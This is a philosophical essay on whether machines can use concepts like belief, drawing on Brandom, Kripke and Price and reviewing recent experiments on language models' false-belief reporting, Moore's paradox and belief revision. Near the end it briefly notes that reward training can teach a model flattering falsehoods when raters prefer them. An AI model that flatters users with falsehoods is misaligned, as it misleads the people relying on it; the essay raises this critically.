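Donald Davidson and John McDowell have raised a related objection about belief and desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a belief is the belief it is because of its role in making sense of behaviour, not its role in causing it. Suppose a woman wants to catch the Leeds train, believes it leaves from platform 4, and walks there. We explain her walk by showing that it was the sensible thing to do. If she walks to platform 9 instead, we look for another belief that would make sense of her walk, or conclude that she has made a mistake, rather than just recording an exception to a generalisation about walkers. Davidson and McDowell argue that norms of good reasoning govern such explanations, so we can't expect the relations they describe to match the causal relations that a science of the mind would discover.

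Some functionalists reply that the norms are idealised descriptions. Just as Boyle's law relates the pressure and volume of a gas under ideal conditions, a theory of belief might describe what normal people would do under ideal conditions. This shows how a theory can be useful even though nobody fits it exactly. But nobody thinks a gas has made an error when it departs from Boyle's law under high pressure, whereas the woman on platform 9 has made one.

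Others accept the norms but deny that they conflict with a causal theory. Fodor held that if the causal relations among someone's states mirror good reasoning closely enough, we have evidence that those states are beliefs and desires. Brian Loar added that the norms are undemanding. For example, people can't in general hold obviously contradictory beliefs or act against their strongest desires. Stephen Stich questioned whether rationality is the test, and suggested that we may instead attribute beliefs to those who reason as we do, including people who make the same mistakes. We immediately understand a roulette player who bets on black after seeing five reds in a row, although his reasoning is bad.

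A functionalist could also say that the standard of correctness needs no special explanation. If a state is the belief that it is raining, it is correct when it is raining and mistaken when it isn't. This depends on the weather, so the believer needs no built-in standard. The reply seems right, but it assumes that causal roles have already made the state a belief about rain rather than about some deviant condition that has matched rain so far. The objection from norms of reason therefore largely reduces to Kripke's problem.

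### Roles with an "ought" in them

Some philosophers conclude that functionalists have been describing the wrong kind of role. Causal functionalism treats a belief's role like that of a valve, which is what the valve does to a flow, while normative functionalism treats it like that of a chess pawn, which is what players may do with the pawn. If a cat knocks a pawn sideways, the rules still forbid that move. *Normative Functionalism in the Pittsburgh School* (2012) uses the term "normative functionalism" for a view shared by Sellars, Brandom and McDowell, that forming judgments and possessing concepts depend largely on responsiveness to norms.

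A causal functionalist would say that people who assert "It is raining" tend to accept "The streets are wet", whereas Brandom would say that they are committed to it, whether they accept it or not. *Games and Workshops* (2010), which criticises him on other points, remarks that anyone who has taught logic knows the difference between what people accept and what they are committed to.

The pawn makes Kripke's problem look easier, because we already call some moves illegal even though players can make them. It also makes the engineer's task look stranger, because a carpenter can carve a bishop but not the rule that it moves diagonally. Brandom makes the same point with the queen's shilling. A man who accepted this coin from a recruiting officer had joined the army. Physically, he had only taken a coin, but from then on others were entitled to punish him if he walked away. An engineer could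 build a robot that takes coins, but its enlistment would not be one of the parts the engineer built.

In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom says that people institute statuses such as commitment and entitlement by their attitudes, that is, by treating one another's performances as correct or incorrect. This suggests that the engineer should build a group of automata, because if they treated one another as committed and entitled, they would thereby have commitments. The question is then whether we can describe "treating as correct" without normative words.

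Brandom thinks causal roles cannot make a use correct or mistaken. He objects to reducing correctness to rewards and punishments because benefit and harm are already normative notions, and because some punishments consist only in a change of status, such as the loss of a licence. Marchettoni (2014), in *Brandom's Theory of the Institution of Norms*, finds neither objection convincing. He imagines drivers who show disapproval only by sounding their horns. We could list the manoeuvres that make each driver honk without using a word such as "wrong".

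In his second example, each member of a community must do a task from list A. Anyone who fails must do one from list B, and anyone who fails again must do one from list C. Only someone who keeps failing receives an ordinary punishment. Moving from A to B is a change of status, but it also changes what the others expect of the person and how they react to her. Marchettoni calls a tendency to change one's other tendencies in this way a second-order disposition. A scorekeeper has many of them, since each claim she hears changes how she will later respond to the speaker.

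He then sketches how a builder might record what a sentence means to a particular speaker. It takes five sets, to which "It is raining" might contribute these entries:

| Set | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Inferences that pass on commitment | to "Water is falling" |
| Inferences that pass on entitlement | to "The streets will be wet" |
| Incompatible sentences | "No water is falling" |
| Situations the sentence reports | rain outside the window |
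| Actions to which it commits the speaker | bringing in the washing |

The speaker's first-order dispositions follow her own sets. Her second-order dispositions add to and delete from what she expects of other speakers as they talk. Marchettoni concludes that one could in principle write instructions for an automaton that behaves rationally, and that Brandom's theory of norms therefore undermines his own pessimism about AI. This conclusion also requires that some procedure could generate all these responses. Some functions from situations to responses can't be computed, so a function could describe a speaker's responses without any program being able to produce them. But if speakers' dispositions do work by orderly steps, the normative vocabulary doesn't refer to an extra component that the engineer has left out.

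### Many rules for one regularity

Treating honking as a sanction raises Kripke's problem again. Suppose drivers have always honked at anyone who overtakes on the inside. One day a driver overtakes on the inside to let an ambulance through, and nobody honks. Perhaps the rule has an exception for ambulances, or perhaps the driver broke the rule and the others forgave her. The past honking fits both rules and endless stranger ones. Sanctions were supposed to distinguish the regularities in driving that express a rule, but they only add another regularity that fits many rules.

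Honking can be a mistake too, as when an impatient driver honks at a learner who has done nothing wrong. If we explain the mistake by saying that others would honk at the impatient driver, we have to ask whether they would be right to. If instead whatever most drivers honk at is wrong by definition, most drivers can never be mistaken about the rules of the road.

Brandom uses arguments of this kind against theories that identify norms with regularities. He also denies that every norm is an explicit rule, because people would then need a further rule for applying each one, and so on forever. He aims for a position between the two, on which norms are implicit in what people do, but we can describe what they do only in normative terms. In *Making it Implicit*, Hattiangadi (2003) argues that this position fails to escape the dilemma even as Brandom understands it. In *Implicit Norms*, Salis (2019)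 defends him with a different understanding of sanctions and an expressivist reading of norms. On such a reading, someone who says that a driver broke the rule is adopting an attitude to the driving and expressing it in words, as the other drivers express theirs by honking. She isn't reporting a further fact about the honking, so she doesn't need the honking to single out one rule.

Laurier (2021), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, doubts that commitment is a normative notion and argues that Brandom is wrong to compare it to obligation. A simple case supports him. A man who says that a shop is open is committed to its door being unlocked. If he finds the door locked, he isn't obliged to keep saying that it is unlocked, because he can withdraw his claim that the shop is open. If commitments aren't obligations, building something that has them may be easier than it seemed, though the builder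 would still have to explain entitlement.

On Marchettoni's proposal, each speaker has her own five sets for every sentence and her own dispositions for assessing other people, and there is no shared norm beyond these. He accepts this consequence, saying that the paradox about following rules "fades away, because rules themselves disappear". But the objection to AI-functionalism was that users of concepts are subject to a standard. On this account, speakers can find one another mistaken, but nothing makes any of their assessments correct. Brandom would want more than this, since he thinks that a whole community can be wrong about what its words commit it to.

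*Games and Workshops* finds a standard outside the community by comparing language to tools instead of games. Chess players as a group can't be wrong about how bishops move, because only their acceptance fixes the rule, but carpenters can be wrong about how to use a hammer. If a technique that other carpenters deplore builds a better house, it is a better way to hammer, because the purpose of carpentry is to build. If words are like hammers, their proper use depends partly on what people use them to achieve, and automata would need purposes of their own before they could speak. The paper allows that a dog can have purposes. When Mac the dog brings his owner a toy to get him to play, he does the right thing if it works. But a purpose, too, shows itself in a limited number of actions, so someone who presses Kripke's problem will ask what makes Mac's purpose getting his owner to play, rather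 than something else that fits everything he has done so far.

### Describing the users instead of the standard

Huw Price distinguishes two questions that a naturalist can ask about words such as "correct" and "means". One is what part of the natural world such a word stands for, which leads people to search for a physical property of being a mistake. The other is how creatures like us use the word and how it benefits us. Price prefers the second question, so he would not look for the standard of correct use among the causes. An anthropologist could answer that question in natural terms without reducing "mistake" to the language of physics.

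His paper "Truth as Convenient Friction" (2003) applies this method to "true". Price imagines speakers who criticise one another for insincerity and for making claims without good grounds, but who have no notion that a sincere and well-supported claim might still be wrong. When two of them disagree, they treat the disagreement as we treat a difference in taste over coffee. Price thinks the idea of truth is useful because it gives speakers who disagree a reason to treat each other's claims as challenges.

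An engineer could make some use of this. Suppose two weather stations on the same roof report "rain" and "dry", each following its own sensor. If they are built like Price's imaginary speakers, they store both reports and carry on. To make disagreement matter, the engineer could have each station respond to a conflicting report by taking new readings and requesting the other's evidence, until one withdraws its report. The engineer might then use "mistake" for a report that a station has to withdraw. This design doesn't require anyone to find malfunction among the sensors' physical properties.

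Price's method assumes that natural terms can describe everything a user of such a word has to do, which is not certain. The anthropologist has to distinguish a speaker who withdraws a claim because the evidence is against it from one who gives way to whoever repeats himself most. But "because the evidence is against it" may not be a description in natural terms. We also can't use the method to determine whether the machine from the sky computes plus or quus. A person who says that 5 is the wrong answer to 68 + 57 is doing arithmetic herself, and Price explains why people make such judgments but does not try to derive them from the wiring.

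### Automata that answer one another

The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani takes a more constructive approach in *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018). In the chapter *This I, or We or It, the Thing, Which Speaks*, he asks how automata that can only arrange symbols could come to mean something by them. He agrees with Searle that symbol manipulation alone would not be enough, but he thinks Searle's Chinese room argument led Searle to make meaning more mysterious than it is and to underestimate what symbols can do. He takes from Brandom the view that the meaning of an expression is fundamentally its justified use in a social practice. So he thinks symbol manipulation does produce meaning when it is combined with the right interaction.

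This fits the point about the coin and the pawn. If a role belongs to a practice, we shouldn't expect to find it by examining one participant. When an automaton prints "It is raining" in an empty room, nobody is there to ask for its grounds. If another automaton is present, it may point out that the water comes from a sprinkler, and the first may withdraw or defend its claim.

However, interaction between automata can't make a use correct or mistaken merely by adding a new kind of cause. Two automata that exchange messages together form one larger automaton. If one has 100 states and the other 200, the pair has at most 20,000, and its table still specifies only what will happen. Two machines that both compute quus would each accept the other's answer of 5 for 68 + 57 and challenge 125. Their agreement would not make 5 the sum, just as a manoeuvre isn't wrong merely because most drivers honk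 at it.

A machine that adds would disagree with such a machine. It might justify its answer by counting out 68 pebbles, then 57 more, and then counting the whole heap. Kripke considered a reply of this kind and pointed out that "count" could also have a deviant meaning, which agrees with ordinary counting only for small heaps. The two machines could keep giving each other reasons without settling which was right.

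Negarestani's argument therefore depends on what "justified" means. If it means only that the other automata stop objecting, the two quus machines have a practice as good as ours. If it means that they ought to stop objecting, he has assumed the standard that Kripke's sceptic asked about. But people teach and correct one another in much the same way, and Kripke's argument applies to their brains too. Anyone who believes that such exchanges give human words their meaning needs a further reason to deny that they could do the same for automata.

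## What tests of language models show about belief words and relevance

Experimenters can test whether a machine produces the right words without first settling what makes a use of a word correct. Two of the disputed abilities can be tested this way. The first is reporting a belief one doesn't share, which anyone who uses "believes" must be able to do. The second is revising one's conclusions when something relevant changes and otherwise leaving them alone, which anyone who talks at all must be able to do. Brandom doubts that an algorithm could build this second ability from abilities that don't involve language.

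### A user's false belief

A machine that keeps one score for itself and another for each speaker should have no trouble reporting a belief it rejects. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested 15 language models on KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and fact. In one of its 13 tasks, a user states a belief and then asks whether he has it. Half of the beliefs are true and half are false. With "suppose" in place of "believe", one of the false ones runs roughly as follows:

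> I suppose that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Do I suppose that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule?
>
> (A) Yes (B) No (C) Undeterminable

The right answer is (A), because the user has just said so. The user is wrong about the pope, who was Urban II, and about the Holy Land, which was under Muslim rule, but these errors don't affect the answer. Google's Gemma 3 12B nevertheless pointed out both errors and answered (B), as Nguyen and Salim (2026) report in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*.

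The KaBLE team later extended the study to 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and older models 38.6% less likely. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that", the newer models' accuracy fell by 1.6% and the older models' by 15.5%. So the newer models had trouble mainly with the beliefs of the person they were talking to. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, who worked on the study, gives the example of a man who tells ChatGPT he believes humans use only 10% of their brains. If he then asks what fraction he believes they use, the chatbot explains that the 10% figure is a myth.

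The models may be misunderstanding the question. People rarely ask what they have just said they believe, so a listener might reasonably assume that the man wants to know whether he is right. In August 2026 Nguyen and Salim tested this explanation on ten models whose weights anyone can download, using 18 expressions, including "believe". With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. With "vaguely remember" it was 50 points higher for true claims, and with "seriously doubt" it was 14 points lower. In a sample of 9,000 answers, 42.9% of the models' written explanations checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, answers with such a check were right 25.1% of the time, and answers without one were right 75.8% of the time.

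Nguyen and Salim then added a reminder that the job was "not fact checking" but answering a question about the user's stated belief. Accuracy on false claims rose in all ten models, including these five:

| Model | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25% | 66% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 35% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 33% | 96% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 85% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97% | 100% |

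One sentence can't have taught a model to tell beliefs from facts, so most of these models must already have been able to do it. Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading closed models, but their result is a reason not to infer from a low score that a model lacks an ability.

A high score can also be misleading, because a program that said "Yes" whenever a question repeated the previous statement would get full marks on this task. That program would fail on false claims in another KaBLE task, which follows the same statement with the question "Is it true that X?" To answer both questions correctly about a false claim, a model has to distinguish what the user accepts from what is true, which a device with a single list of accepted sentences couldn't do.

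### Denying a belief of one's own

Belief words are harder to use about oneself than KaBLE suggests. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves may be true. In Brandom's terms, the speaker undertakes a commitment while denying that she acknowledges it. The sentence is no longer odd if she is only reading the first half aloud rather than asserting it.

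Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested Moore's sentences, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", on 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5. They built the sentences from 200 simple claims and asked the models whether what a speaker called Robin said made sense. Overall, the models accepted Moore's sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference. But when Robin read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and then added "but I don't believe that", acceptance rose by 53 points if the models reasoned in writing first, and by 40 if they didn't. The worksheet had much less effect on "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", in which Robin reads nothing aloud. Acceptance of that sentence fell by 4 points with written reasoning and rose by 10 without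 it. The models' judgments therefore depended on whether Robin was asserting the claim, and not just on the words.

To look for the reasoning behind these judgments, the researchers also described Robin's situation and asked what she might say, and separately gave her words and asked what situation she might be in. Suppose she has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but believes it isn't. Most of the models expected her to say that it isn't safe, and ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe that". Yet when given that sentence, the same models accepted this situation as a possible explanation. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned Moore's paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning.

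That is some evidence of a recalled rule, though a philosophy student might also mention Moore and still understand why the sentence is odd. Zheng and colleagues compared models with people only on the simpler question of which sentences make sense, so the experiment doesn't show that people would do better.

### What Alice missed

Psychologists have tested children's grasp of belief since the 1980s with stories like this one. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will say that Sally will look for the marble in the basket.

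Language models could have memorised this story, so researchers need new ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Michal Kosinski had an assistant write forty, and found that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman instead made small changes to familiar stories. In one familiar story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so she could see the popcorn, but in cases like this GPT-3.5 often still attributed the false belief to the character.

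Those results are now out of date. Newer models might have learned the answers to Ullman's published stories, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new ones on the same principles for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They found that models trained to reason before answering were consistently less sensitive to such changes. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a test with four containers, in which one character moves an object belonging to another. GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% that the owner would look where she had left the object, and 0% that she would look where it now was. Human adults did worse in a 2007 experiment by Birch and Bloom, where those who knew the object's true location thought it more likely that the owner would look there than those who didn't know.

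A model can't rely on a memorised answer if it has to create the false belief itself. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave six models 600 tasks in which they had to make characters believe certain things, some true and some false, without talking to them. For example, a model might let a guest see a clock in a cupboard, send her out of the room and then move the clock. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to do better than the human participants. However, people's results varied less when the researchers moved the same task from a hospital to a wedding reception.

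An experiment on older and smaller models, such as Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, gives a better idea of how much patterns in text can explain. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), Trott, Taylor and colleagues measured which word 41 open-weight models predicted next after a new story in which someone moves John's book. In 14 of them, the predicted location depended in the right way on whether John had seen the book being moved. The best model was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people and 50% for guessing.

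Both models and people were also more inclined to attribute a false belief when the last sentence began "John thinks the book is in the" than when it began "John looks for the book in the". People often say "thinks" when they suspect that someone is wrong, and a model could learn this from text. The word affected people no more than it affected some of the models, so learning from text might explain its effect on people. But what John had seen affected people's answers more than any model's, so these models don't show that learning from text is enough to explain that effect.

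Sahin and two colleagues investigated how a model gets the right answer. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026), they compared three kinds of problem, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B:

- Alice sees where something is, and then either watches or misses a change.
- A photograph shows a scene that later changes or stays the same.
- A Python program makes "b" either a copy of the list "a" or another name for it, and then changes "a". A copy keeps the old values, while another name for the list gives the new ones.

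In all three kinds of problem, something may still represent how things used to be. Largely the same components of the network responded to the mismatch between this representation and how things are now, and a later group of components then retrieved the answer. The researchers also recorded how the network's activity differed between outdated and up-to-date photographs, and added this difference to its activity while the model processed a story about Alice. Adding the photograph difference pushed the answer towards the old location slightly more strongly than adding the corresponding difference from belief stories did.

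Part of the ability to report false beliefs seems to come from a simpler ability that has nothing special to do with minds, which is good news for AI-functionalists but weakens the test as evidence. Unlike an outdated photograph, Alice has made a mistake. If noticing a mismatch is enough to pass, passing doesn't show that the model can treat Alice as answerable for what she believes, as a scorekeeper must. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also does something specific to beliefs. The human brain seems to, since one region responds considerably more to false beliefs than to false photographs.

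### One sentence too many

The simplest way to test whether a solver can ignore irrelevant information is to add an irrelevant sentence to a problem. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) describes an arithmetic problem in which "You have a cat and a dog" comes with a 46% probability that the cat weighs 325 grams and the dog 148. The researchers found that a small Qwen3 model gave such additions substantially more weight in calculating its answer when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

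Some earlier experiments inserted sentences unrelated to the problem, which a program might learn to filter out by their subject alone. *DAGGER* (2026) therefore adds quantities that belong to people and things connected with the problem. A question about one girl's mangoes, for instance, might also mention how many her cousin has. *BanglaMATH* (2025) found that adding two details of this kind to school mathematics problems in Bengali reduced the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures don't set a limit on what models can ignore.

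These tests also pose a different problem from the one that worried Brandom. Someone who reads a cat's weight in an arithmetic problem has some reason to think it matters, because people don't usually mention things for no purpose. In Brandom's problem, a speaker must keep ignoring things nobody has mentioned, such as Fodor's fridge. Language models seem to do this easily. A model explaining why a man in Lisbon needs glasses doesn't normally bring up the oldest inhabitant of Provo, although it could discuss her if asked. Noticing the rare occasion when such a fact matters is harder, and adding irrelevant sentences doesn't test that.

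### When a reason goes away

A good test has to include both relevant and irrelevant facts. Otherwise a machine could pass by always changing its answer, if all the facts were relevant, or by never changing it, if none were.

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) generates such tests with made-up words, so that a model can't answer from memory. A simplified item might state that kitylus are normally atool and that Bim is a kitylu. The model should conclude that Bim is atool. It should drop that conclusion if it learns that Bim belongs to a special group of kitylus that aren't atool, but keep it if it learns that some other group isn't atool. The full set has 900 conversations, with questions after each new fact.

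Nearly all of the nine models handled facts that supported their current answer better than facts that defeated it. The table gives the difference in percentage points for rules with exceptions, as in the first part of the example, and for properties that groups inherit from larger groups.

| Model | Rules with exceptions | Inherited properties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, standard mode | 94 | 25 |
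| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9 | 25 |
| Qwen3-32B, answering directly | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | 1 | 7 |

On rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 gave the right new answer only 3.5% of the time when a fact defeated its conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly identified such a fact as weakening the conclusion in 95.4% of cases, but correctly judged whether the conclusion still held in only 20.3%. It could apparently recognise that a fact was relevant without acting on it.

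Some models were good at ignoring facts about other groups. GPT-5.1 and Gemma 4 31B wrongly changed their answers after fewer than 1% of these facts, whereas Llama 3.1 8B did so after 36%. GPT-5.1 also got more than 70% of all the questions about inherited properties right, so it wasn't just keeping its answers whatever it was told.

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, found the opposite error. In their simplest task, candidates A, B and C have scores of 7, 9 and 5. The rule is to choose whoever has priority, or the highest scorer if nobody does. B has priority, so B is the right choice. When the experimenter withdraws B's priority, B is still the right choice because B has the highest score.

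All ten models, open-weight and fairly small, chose correctly at first. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. Some answers seemed to treat a candidate who had lost priority as eliminated. When the models gave a brief reason before answering, the 46.7% figure rose to 74.5%. Asking them to review the remaining evidence helped only a little. Further training on the task helped a great deal with that task, but much less with other kinds of problem.

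A scorekeeper needs this ability when Ann loses one of her reasons for thinking that the town hall is on fire. The models in Park and colleagues' experiment tended to drop the conclusion along with the reason, while those that Sadhu and colleagues tested tended to keep the conclusion after something had defeated it. Both groups of models may have been responding to the kind of message they received instead of working out again what followed. Writing out its reasoning gives a model room to work this out, and it almost removed Qwen3-32B's bias on rules with exceptions. This suggests that the failures of models that answer without written reasoning are a poor guide to what an automaton can do.

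Even a perfect score would not answer part of Brandom's argument. The experimenters can mark the answers only because they have decided in advance which facts bear on which conclusions. A speaker deciding whether the library is on fire has no list of relevant facts, and neither does anyone checking her judgment.

### Skill with fixed premises

Mathematics provides the most impressive evidence that models can draw inferences. In 2026, AI models produced proofs that computers checked step by step. Finding such proofs takes great skill at inference.

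Proving theorems is a different skill from revising beliefs about the world, because new information can overturn the conclusion that a match will light, but not a valid proof. The skills overlap, since someone looking for a proof needs a sense of what is relevant to choose a few useful results from the vast number that mathematicians have established. But she can check whether her choice has produced a proof, whereas a speaker has no comparable way to check that she has considered everything that bears on whether a building is on fire.

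Tests like these can establish whether a machine has an ability, how far it extends and what disrupts it, but not whether a machine that answers "Alice thinks it is still in the basket" is using the concept of belief. Searle allowed the man in his room to give perfect answers in Chinese, so he could accept these scores, or much better ones, and still deny that the machine understood the word "thinks".

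## Whether language models make commitments

Searle looks for understanding inside the machine, while philosophers who follow Brandom ask what the machine does among other speakers, and in particular whether it commits itself to anything when it produces a sentence. These philosophers largely agree on what it takes to use a concept, but they disagree about whether language models meet those requirements.

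Brandom (2026) restates his general view in *How to synthesize the traditions of pragmatism and analytical philosophy?*, an address to Ukrainian philosophers. He doesn't mention language models there and doesn't seem to have published an opinion on them elsewhere. Both sides could quote the address. He credits Kant with seeing that what makes us rational is "a matter of function" and not some special stuff in us, which functionalists should welcome. But the function he means is taking responsibility for judgments and actions, and he thinks this depends on people's roles in a social practice.

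Someone who takes part in such a practice draws inferences, keeps track of what speakers have committed themselves to, is bound by what she has said, and can be sanctioned for getting things wrong. She can usually also see some of the things she talks about and act on them. A machine or a person might meet some of these requirements and fail others.

### Inferences and rules

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the especially bold view that advanced language models have beliefs, desires, intentions and understanding. They start from everyday descriptions of models, such as that ChatGPT answered a question about Portugal, rather than from Brandom's theory or any other theory of mind. Anyone who answers a question normally understands it and knows something about its subject, and whoever knows something believes it. They argue that if we accept the everyday description, we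 should also accept that the model understands, knows and believes things, unless someone gives us a good reason not to.

A follower of Brandom would question the claim that the model "answered". We also say that a calculator answers 13 when someone enters 156 ÷ 12, and nobody concludes that it knows arithmetic. We have more reason to say that the model answered, because it can go on to explain and defend what it said. But then that ability is what supports the conclusion that the model knows something, and the word "answered" adds little.

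Marchettoni, who doesn't mind how opaque a network is, relies on this further ability. He thinks a system belongs in the space of reasons, Sellars's name for the setting in which people justify what they say, if it can play the game of giving and asking for reasons. It is hard to say what playing that game requires.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's account of meaning suits language models better than its rivals do. Paul Grice explained meaning by what speakers intend, so to apply his theory we would first have to find out whether a model has intentions. They think theories that explain meaning by a sentence's truth conditions also fit badly, because what counts as true for a model depends on its training data. Brandom starts from the norms for using a sentence, which we can study without deciding whether the model has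 a mind.

Brandom's account requires speakers with commitments, even though it doesn't require a prior theory of mind. We can describe what follows from a printed sentence such as "It is raining" without supposing that the printer has claimed anything, and we could treat a model's text the same way. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge significant tensions between Brandom's philosophy and the way networks process language.

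Sambrotta (2026) argues in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* that models don't even draw inferences in the sense that matters. People teach children to infer by treating what they say as right or wrong and expecting them to answer for it. Models instead learn which words tend to follow which, so their output matches the patterns of good inference, but they don't follow its rules.

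This description of training is out of date in one respect. Engineers also reward models for solving a mathematics problem correctly or writing a program that passes its tests, and a wrong answer gets no reward however likely its words are. The rest of the objection, that no pattern of behaviour shows which rule a system is following, is Kripke's problem, which arises for people as well as artefacts.

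### Keeping score

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Enzo Fenoglio holds that a language model only proposes moves in a conversation, because the person talking to it does all the scorekeeping. On his view, only people answer for the consequences, and a sentence that nobody reads has no standing.

Models appear to do some scorekeeping. They can list a writer's claims, point out that two conflict, and ask her which one she wants to keep. The case is stronger for agents, which are language models that software equips with memory and tools for long tasks. Suppose two agents are working on a shop's stock program. One reports that the program now handles returns. The other runs it, finds that it counts a returned coat twice, and rejects the report. The first agent then withdraws its claim.

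Fenoglio would say that this exchange had effects but no standing until a person read it or used the result. If two human programmers had done the same, we would say that one of them made a false claim at midnight and took it back at one o'clock, even if nobody else ever heard about it. He treats the two cases differently because the programmers occupy a position in a practice where others can challenge and penalise them. Having such a position is not a matter of ability, so he thinks no improvement in a model's abilities would show that it has commitments.

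On this view, having commitments resembles holding a licence to sell wine. The town can grant a person the licence without any change in her, and she doesn't get it by becoming better at selling wine. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position, so his objection applies to all machines under present institutions, however capable, but perhaps not to every possible machine.

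However, position and ability are probably not as separate as this. A town couldn't make a parrot a speaker by resolving to treat its squawks as claims, because the parrot couldn't respond to a challenge. A machine that can respond to challenges is at least a candidate for being a speaker.

People already say things like "You told me the museum was open on Mondays" to chatbots. If people institute commitments by treating one another as committed, as Brandom believes, Fenoglio needs to explain why treating chatbots this way is only projection. The best explanation may be that people do it half-heartedly. Someone who finds the museum shut may scold the chatbot, but she will write to the company if she wants compensation.

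### Being bound by what one said

Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, looked for commitments in a single exchange with a Claude Sonnet model in November 2025. It consisted of three prompts, which ran roughly as follows:

| Prompt | The model's answer |
|---|---|
| Should governments ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends? | No. They can give "genuine comfort", and regulation would be better than a ban. |
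| Reconsider this in terms of emotional dependency, manipulative targeting and the commodification of intimacy. | These concerns call for stronger regulation, but still not for a ban. |
| Long-term studies show that they increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. Does this conflict with what you said about comfort? | Yes. A ban would be easier to defend if the harm were severe and widespread. |

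Muhammad concludes that the model could describe how a rational speaker would revise her view but didn't clearly revise its own. It never said that its earlier claim about comfort was false.

One could score the exchange more favourably. A nightly drink can comfort a man while it slowly ruins his health, so the studies are consistent with the comfort being genuine. The model also had only the user's word that the studies existed. A careful scorekeeper can add such a claim to the user's score without adding it to her own, and "if the data showed" is a natural way to do so. Muhammad replies that the hedging left it unclear what the model was committed to, though caution isn't a problem in itself. In any case, we can't infer what models in general do from one conversation with one model.

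Muhammad accepts that many people would have hedged in the same way, but says that human lapses occur within a practice that can repair them. A friend can remind a woman a week later of what she said, and she can admit she was wrong and treat the correction as binding from then on. He argues that nothing holds Claude to its earlier answers in this way, and that readers supply most of the continuity themselves.

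With an ordinary chatbot, it isn't clear who the speaker is. The same network may tell one user that a restaurant is open and another that it closed last year, and neither conversation affects the other. If the network is the speaker, it constantly contradicts itself. If each conversation has its own speaker, that speaker may be fairly consistent, but nobody can reach it from a new conversation.

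Language models' lack of lasting memory is largely a fact about present design, and agents with memory already partly change this. An agent that keeps notes on a project for a month can look up what it said on the first day, and its colleagues can hold it to that. Some people with severe amnesia also depend on notebooks, even if the agent consults its notes only because someone designed it to. A man who forgets by lunch what he said at breakfast can still make a claim at breakfast, defend it and take it back. So making a claim can't require lasting memory, although the practice of making claims would be hard to sustain if nobody had any.

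### Being open to sanction

In 2023 *Nature* and two organisations that advise editors called for a ban on naming ChatGPT as an author, on the grounds that it can't take responsibility for what it writes, but they accepted that such a system might contribute to research. Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, objects that these positions are inconsistent, because if understanding a concept involves taking responsibility for how one uses it, a system that can't take responsibility doesn't understand what it writes.

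Sambrotta explains responsibility through sanctions. When a roommate eats our leftovers, we blame him, which helps teach him not to do it again. To hold a machine responsible, we would have to be able to teach it in the same way. Sambrotta thinks we can't, because current machines cannot appreciate anything as a punishment or a reward, though he allows that future ones might.

Engineers do train models with something they call reward. In one common method, people compare two answers to the same question, and a second network learns to give each answer a score, r. Arai and Tsugawa give the quantity that this training tries to make small, which for a single comparison is:

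> loss = −ln σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31 and the network's scores change more. Engineers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, while limiting how far it departs from its earlier behaviour.

Arai and Tsugawa find a source of norms in this process and propose that truth, for a language model, is a matter of consensus. Brandom couldn't accept that standard, since he thinks a whole community can be wrong. The people who compare answers may prefer a flattering falsehood, and training will then reward it.

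The training also differs from blame in its timing, because most of it happens before anyone uses the model. When a user corrects a chatbot, its weights normally stay the same, and it may make the same mistake with someone else a minute later. Engineers could change this, and an agent with memory can already record a correction.

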